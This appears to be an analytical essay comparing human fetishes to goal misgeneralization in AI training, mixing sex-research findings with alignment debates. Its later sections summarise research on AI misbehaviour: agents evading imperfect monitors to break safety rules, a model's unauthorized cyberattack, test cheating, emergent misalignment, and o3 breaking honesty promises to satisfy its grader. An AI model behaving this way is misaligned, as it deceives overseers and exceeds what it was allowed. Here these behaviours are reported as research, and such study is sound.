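Humans do seem to imprint to some extent. *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences* combines a large study of men with an earlier twin study of women, and concludes that heterosexual people imprint on the eye colour of their opposite-sex parent, unless that parent seemed cold and unjustly punitive. Shared genes could explain why partners resemble parents in many such studies, so Larva and Rantala point to a study of adopted Hungarian women, which found results consistent with imprinting on their adoptive fathers. But a preference for brown eyes is well within ordinary attraction and very different from a latex fetish.

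Laboratory conditioning has produced modest effects. Larva and Rantala describe an early experiment in which Rachman and Hodgson showed five men photographs of nude women in knee-length boots. Three of the men later also responded to other kinds of women's shoes. This is the kind of generalization Alexander has in mind, but the experiment had only five subjects, and most studies from that period had poor samples and weak controls.

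*Pavlovian conditioning of sexual interests in human males* (1998) compared two groups of ten men. One group saw a picture of a woman paired 11 times with a sexual film, and the other saw the picture 11 times on its own. Arousal to the picture rose by 10% in the first group and fell by 11% in the second, so about half of the difference came from men losing interest in a picture they had seen repeatedly. The picture was also of a woman rather than something sexually neutral.

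Brom, Laan and colleagues (2014), in *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses*, used neutral pictures instead, pairing them with physical stimulation in 40 men and 62 women. Women responded more strongly than men to the paired picture, the reverse of the sex difference in sheep and goats, although those animals were imprinting.

A lasting fetish is a much larger effect than any of these, and specialists disagree about how far conditioning can explain it. Hsu and Bailey (2020) criticized such explanations in *The Poverty of Conditioning Explanations for Sexual Interests*. Pfaus, Quintana and colleagues (2020) replied in *Conditioning of Sexual Interests and Paraphilias in Humans Is Difficult to See*. If they are right that conditioning is probably the cause but is virtually impossible to test in humans, the human half of Alexander's analogy will have to keep relying on studies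 of rats and quail.

### Interest and exclusive interest

Alexander suggests that a few people's interests centre on something other than procreative sex. Testing this would require a survey that separates people who like something from people who need it, which the usual prevalence surveys don't do. Larva and Rantala cite an Australian survey in which 2% of men and 1.4% of women had taken part in BDSM in the previous year. In a Belgian survey, 47% of people had ever tried a BDSM-related activity, and another 22% had fantasized about one. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Neither figure shows how many people have an interest that displaces procreative sex, which would be the human counterpart of an agent that runs past the coin. And something that nearly half of a population has tried looks more like ordinary variation than a rare failure of learning.

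Aella asked people to rate their interest in about 120 fetishes from 0 to 5. The survey got about 30,000 responses, but they came from social media and links in an earlier survey. Aella trusts the data more for comparing fetishes than for estimating how common they are. Across the list, popularity and taboo had a correlation of −0.75, so the more taboo an interest was, the fewer people tended to share it or the less strongly they tended to feel it.

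We can't tell from the correlation whether taboo discourages an interest or rarity makes it taboo. Alexander suspects that familiarity matters a good deal. He believes, though he admits he is no historian of sex, that people saw oral sex as a bizarre perversion until the mid-20th century, when it caught on and many people found they were disposed to enjoy it. If he is right, what adults come to want depends partly on what is familiar in their culture, and prevalence is a poor guide to how often childhood learning goes wrong.

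### Explanations in which less goes wrong

Several of Alexander's commenters thought that fetishes might not be mistakes. Erusian, who had raised the example of lingerie, argued that sex in social species has always involved roles, rituals and display as well as intercourse, and that these can themselves improve an animal's fitness. In *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*, Alexander replied that he couldn't see how this explained people who feel nothing unless their partner is in head-to-toe black leather. Both may be right about different people. If attention to display is part of what evolution selected for, a mild interest in clothing is not a misgeneralization. An exclusive interest still could be, because the person is then attracted to the signal instead of the mate it was supposed to advertise.

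Giles English, who blogs on the subject, explained BDSM as an exaggeration of ordinary mating strategies. A dominant person may find it easier to keep a mate or secure resources, and choosing a dominant partner may bring protection and more successful children. BDSM would then be a superstimulus for people already inclined towards either strategy. Alexander published this explanation without replying to it.

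Larva and Rantala later made a similar proposal and supported it with a Dutch study of practitioners. Among the women, 75.6% preferred the submissive role and 8% the dominant one. Among the men, 48.3% preferred to be dominant and 33.4% to be submissive. The women's answers fit the theory well, but a third of the men are exceptions, which is a lot. English allows for submissive strategies in both sexes, which accounts for the exceptions but makes the theory compatible with almost any figures.

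If English is right, the genome specifies a response to dominance and the person does respond to dominance, so the brain hasn't learned the wrong category. At most, the inborn response has a weakness that an exaggerated imitation can exploit, which is closer to reward misspecification.

Despite his objection about stubbed toes, Alexander agreed with Byrnes that physiological arousal played a part. He thought it mattered most when it arose in a sex-like way, for instance through another person's touch. In 2025, Byrnes proposed a narrower version in *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers*. In this version, arousal has to jump just as someone is noticing or thinking about a particular person, and it helps if that person seems to be a friend. This answers the objection, because a stubbed toe doesn't usually draw attention to anyone.

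But Byrnes proposes this mechanism mainly for women, and he isn't sure it explains fetishes. His evidence is also thin. He relies heavily on a story told by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who mistook the first symptoms of flu for attraction to the man she was having coffee with. And the new version doesn't explain fetishes for latex or cartoon animals any better than the old one did.

It does include a rival explanation of foot fetishes. Byrnes notes that feet, like the front of the neck, are sensitive and ticklish, and that people reflexively protect them, so a touch there is arousing. Alexander's explanation, based on the brain's map of the body, gives no reason to expect anything similar for the neck. A commenter on Aella's survey reported that in their own data, straight men and lesbian women were more interested in feet than gay men and straight women were. Neither theory explains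 why people attracted to women would be more interested in feet, since everyone has ticklish feet and presumably much the same body map.

If Byrnes is right about arousal, the fault is mostly in the inborn wiring. Like the agent with the claw, the brain learns accurately from a signal that responds to too many things.

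## Does the comparison carry over to the training of AI?

Developers may never have to rely on such a crude signal. Natural selection can change the genome, but it can't correct a child who is learning the wrong lesson. Developers can watch what a model does, reward it directly and tell it in words what they want. Alexander conceded this in the original post, where he called direct training "a much higher bandwidth and less lossy communication channel". If that settles the question, fetishes show only how badly a goal can come through a channel narrower than the one developers have.

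### Rewarding the act or the thought

Byrnes thought the comparison was less clear-cut. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*, he agreed that developers can reward many behaviours that the genome can't, because an inborn reward needs a fairly simple detector to trigger it. But he called rewarding behaviour "a terrible idea" for alignment. A system that does the right thing to please its judges looks the same from outside as one that does it for the right reason, so the reward also encourages deception. He argued that the genome makes some thoughts rewarding and others not.

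A parent who praises a child for giving away a toy can't tell whether the child wanted to make a friend happy or just wanted praise, and may strengthen both motives. An inborn circuit that responded to the thought of the friend's pleasure would strengthen only the desire to make the friend happy.

Fetishes fit Byrnes's argument poorly, though. If arousal reinforces thoughts, it will reinforce thoughts of latex as readily as thoughts of a partner once latex triggers it. Access to thoughts helps only if the signal picks out the right ones, and Turner's argument about concepts that form after birth suggests that the genome often can't ensure that it does.

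His criticism of rewarding behaviour holds up better. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version of the calculation, breaking the rule adds g to the agent's expected reward before any penalty, the monitor catches it with probability p, and the penalty is c. Breaking the rule then raises the agent's expected reward whenever g > pc. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 50, the monitor has to catch more than one violation in five for breaking the rule to lower the expected reward.

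Baum argues that training under these conditions can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what its developers want. It can also favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning, so a reward for behaviour shapes the agent's thoughts in a direction that nobody chose. More training may make things worse, because the agent gets better at evading the monitor and p falls. Separate alignment training may not help either, if the agent can tell it apart from its ordinary tasks. The argument is based on an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, but Baum offers it as an explanation of the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack despite safety instructions that it appeared to understand.

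There is also good evidence for Alexander's side. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of them cheated, in 88% of episodes overall. When the researchers added one sentence stating whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. In 279 of those, the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. A genome cannot convey this kind of instruction. But someone has to notice the ambiguity before they can add the sentence, just as someone had to think of moving the coin. An agent that obeys the sentence may also still be trying to please its judge.

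Developers can also train a model on reasons. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training on the reason for a behaviour improves how the behaviour generalizes. *RightDiff* (2026) describes models that judge which of two responses is better. A model rewarded only for the right verdict did about as well on that reward as one also rewarded for its reasoning. But over 200 training steps, the verdict-only model's stated reasons drifted from the real differences between the responses, and it guessed from surface cues. Adding the two rewards didn't work well, because a model could still earn some reward for plausible commentary on a wrong verdict. Written reasons are also a kind of behaviour, so these methods come closer to what Byrnes wants but don't achieve it.

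### Ice cream and latex

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, doubts that the usual examples involve misgeneralization at all. One such example is ice cream, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, has used to show how evolved tastes go astray. Pope argues that a person who eats ice cream finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again, which is what reward is supposed to do. On his account, the ancestral environment isn't part of this person's training, because nobody alive today learned anything there. A modern human is therefore a new learner in a new environment, not an old learner whose training no longer applies. Pope advises developers to avoid rewarding bad actions, which he admits isn't easy.

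Critics replied that this only moves the fault to the choice of reward. Developers who choose a reward because it is simple may find that it favours something they didn't want, which is reward misspecification. One commenter also suggested an example of misgeneralization within a single lifetime, in which someone learns from ice cream that licking cold things is pleasant, then licks a metal pole in winter.

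Some fetishes could fit Pope's account. The quail that mated with a cloth object were repeating something that had been rewarding. But people usually want sex before they have had any, and Alexander's stories tend to begin in childhood, so there may be no rewarded sexual act to repeat.

Pope's account can cover these cases too if arousal itself counts as reward. Someone who finds a picture arousing may look at it again, think about it later and become more interested each time. This explains how the interest grows, but it doesn't explain the first response to something like latex, which came before any reward from it. If latex set off an inborn detector directly, the person learned accurately from a faulty reward, as Pope would say. If the brain's category for smooth skin already included latex, the generalization came before the reward.

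The cartoon animal is harder for Pope to explain. Arousal at the character strengthens the response to some feature of it, but doesn't determine which one. If the person later responds to animal features in characters without any of the original human appeal, the interest has spread beyond what was rewarding, as it did with the metal pole.

Beren Millidge, another alignment researcher, thinks sexuality develops mostly without reinforcement learning, because desire comes before experience and people often still want sex after a bad first experience. If he is right, arousal may express a preference that formed in some other way, and Alexander would be wrong to treat it as the reward that trains the preference. But Millidge's evidence mainly concerns rewards from sex itself, and it doesn't rule out an inborn circuit that makes certain sights or thoughts rewarding long before anyone acts on them.

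### A designer instead of evolution

Pope's complaint about the ancestral environment is part of a wider dispute over whether evolution is the right comparison. The analogy is still in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), for example, explains inner misalignment with contraception and the human taste for sweet food. Kaj Sotala, whose essay on genetic fitness disputes the analogy's first premise, argues that natural selection doesn't optimize for fitness in the way that a developer optimizes an AI for a task.

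He illustrates this with a breeder who has 100 moths and likes pale ones. All the palest moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In one generation, the gene variant for paleness goes from 60% to 67.5% of the total. Each copy of it leaves 45 copies on average, while each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. Those two averages are the variants' fitness. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was. In nature the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better in England's sooty industrial cities, and pale ones did better again once the pollution fell.

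On this view, selection gave people several desires, including for sex, for children and for looking after children, and most people still have them. Even contraception is less of a break with the past than it seems, because foragers also limited family size, through infanticide or neglect. Sotala concludes that an AI trained steadily towards one thing might hold on to it better than the standard analogy suggests, though he is wary of drawing strong conclusions from any analogy.

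A critic accepted most of the biology but still thought the analogy reasonable, arguing that selection favoured dark moths because they survived and reproduced, so reproduction is closer to being the target than any colour is. Sotala replied that a desire can persist in a new environment where it no longer serves its original purpose, but he rejected the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognizable.

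Alexander needs only the weaker claim. Sotala's argument is also weaker against fetishes than against contraception. Selection presumably favoured attraction to possible mates, and an exclusive interest in an object misses that target even if we ignore fitness.

Byrnes doesn't find the evolution analogy useful either, but he thinks an analogy with learning within a human lifetime can replace it. He imagines a designer called Ev, who creates humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and writes its reward function, so that injury hurts and sugar is pleasant to a degree that depends on their hunger. She tests and adjusts the design on the savannah, then leaves humanity alone until the present. She would probably be surprised to find people avoiding ladders out of superstition, taking drugs to suppress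 the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Ev corresponds to the developers, learning within a lifetime to a training run, and an adult human to a trained AI.

This version suits Alexander's argument well. His evolutionary message is in effect part of a reward function, and a person learns the wrong lesson within their own lifetime. Fetishes would easily count as one of Ev's surprises.

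Pope also prefers learning within a lifetime as a comparison, so he and Byrnes disagree mostly about how much control developers keep. Ev never intervenes once she has finished, while developers can change a model's data and rewards throughout training. But Byrnes expects some future AIs to act for long periods without detailed human approval and to invent technologies that nobody planned for. One of Pope's critics added that an AI that keeps learning while deployed will receive rewards its developers didn't individually choose. Another commenter replied that it needn't learn while deployed, because developers could record the events that surprised it and retrain it on them later. Ev's story therefore fits a system that keeps learning unsupervised much better than one that learns only when its developers retrain it.

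### What a 95% success rate would mean

Even if the comparison holds, the failures might be rare. In December 2022, before Alexander wrote his post, Millidge presented human sexuality as an impressive success of alignment. Sexual desire mostly begins at puberty, after the brain has spent a decade learning from experiences that the genome can't control. Hormones drive much of the change, and they are too diffuse to wire particular connections. Yet nearly everyone comes to want sex, typically of a kind that would have led to children in the ancestral environment. Millidge put the success rate above 95% and wrote that he would be "pretty happy" with such odds for AI.

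The figure depends on what counts as a failure. Millidge assumed, for the sake of argument, that the biological target is heterosexual sex that leads to children, and he counted homosexuality, asexuality and paraphilias (a clinical term for unusual sexual interests) as departures from it. Commenters objected that sex also bonds people socially, and that someone without children can help to raise nieces and nephews. Another commenter doubted that this help makes up for having no children, because a person's siblings would have to raise two extra children for each one the person didn't have. To the extent that these benefits are real, Millidge counted some successes as failures.

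Other definitions of failure change the rate much more. If any interest outside procreative sex is a failure, the Belgian survey of BDSM alone would put the rate near half. If only an interest that displaces procreative sex is a failure, the rate is probably low, but the usual surveys don't measure it. If the target is children rather than sex, Alexander's figure of about 1.5 children per couple in rich countries looks like widespread failure.

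Even a true success rate of 95% would be less reassuring for AI than for humans. A human population can tolerate many people with fetishes, because one person's fetish doesn't prevent others from having children. But copies of an AI model share the same parameters, so a goal that goes wrong in training is wrong in every copy. If each new model had an independent 95% chance of turning out well, the chance that ten in a row would do so would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Developers can improve these odds by testing models and discarding bad ones, provided that the tests reveal the problem.

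Millidge's better point is that a drive as reliable as the sex drive is possible at all. The genome produces it through a very narrow channel, and developers have much more control over a model, both during and after training. But one commenter doubted that even an alignment drive as strong as the sex drive would put us in a good position, because people often put other things ahead of sex and an AI might do the same with alignment.

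### Strange goals and safe behaviour

The danger from a strange goal depends partly on how single-mindedly an AI pursues it. Peter Gerdes, another commenter in *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*, thought fetishes were evidence against the common assumption that more intelligent systems will be more coherent. He used "coherent" to mean behaving as if pursuing one simple quantity, as in the stock example of an AI that makes as many paperclips as it can. Human desires look more like those of a "paperclip hipster", who appreciates the weird beauty of uncommon paperclips.

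This evidence is weak because Gerdes considers only one kind of mind, and testing the assumption would require comparing more and less intelligent minds. A strange goal can also be coherent. People can pursue unusual interests with great patience and planning, and an AI might do the same.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith 2025) gives a stronger reason to think that strange motivations could be safe. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. By Carlsmith's account, they worry that training will leave AIs with a tangle of alien drives that happen to score well, and that those drives will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations.

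Carlsmith agrees that this would be a serious problem in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could, since even a minor flaw in those goals might matter. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions in safe ways, which leaves more room for error. The most important motivations would be those that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue. These could be quite unlike human motivations, as long as they worked on the dangerous inputs the AI actually received. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

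The human case is partly similar, because we can't tell from someone's fetish whether they keep promises or respect a refusal. But people with fetishes have the usual human reasons for doing both, while an AI might have strange motives even for its good conduct. Carlsmith accepts that such motives would make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and that an AI with some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't quite rule out. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, but thinks relying on such refusals from smarter-than-human AIs "seems extremely dangerous".

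### When the grader and the developer disagree

Researchers can now train a language model on a narrow set of examples and check what else it learns. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on a wide range of questions unrelated to code. Good traits can spread too. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, trained a small open model on traits such as truthfulness and found improvements in areas the training hadn't covered, although two other models showed much weaker effects. How far a new behaviour spreads also depends on what the model learned before. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an earlier round of training made later lessons spread more widely across contexts, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours.

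As in Alexander's account, the examples fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one, and the learner learned one that its trainers hadn't stated. But Betley and colleagues deliberately taught GPT-4o to do something bad. A closer parallel would be a model that learned the wrong goal from feedback that mostly favoured the right behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for something like this, namely whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. When the two agree, the model's behaviour doesn't show which it is following, just as attraction to smooth skin doesn't show whether someone is attracted to smooth people or to smooth surfaces.

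The researchers used saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from early and late in a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each version then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task.

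The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The early copy did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. As a control, the researchers measured which of two authorities the model sided with on coding style. Its tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less.

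Højmark and colleagues compare such a model to the agent that ran past the coin. They don't compare it to a fetish, and that comparison is looser, because latex only resembles something that the evolutionary message favours, while the grader is the source of the reward. In Alexander's scheme, a model that seeks its grader's approval is closer to the fear of an AI that seizes control of its own reward, which he had set aside as a concern from about 2015.

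A model that accurately predicts its grader may also be harder to correct than the coin agent. Researchers fixed that agent by moving the coin, but this model will earn the reward however they change the training environment, so the training algorithm has nothing to correct. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it. The model behaves as its developers intended, but for the wrong reason, which was Byrnes's worry about rewarding behaviour.

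The finding may not extend to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it during a training course by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This makes it risky to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect, though it doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because Olmo 3 and o3 are different models with different training.
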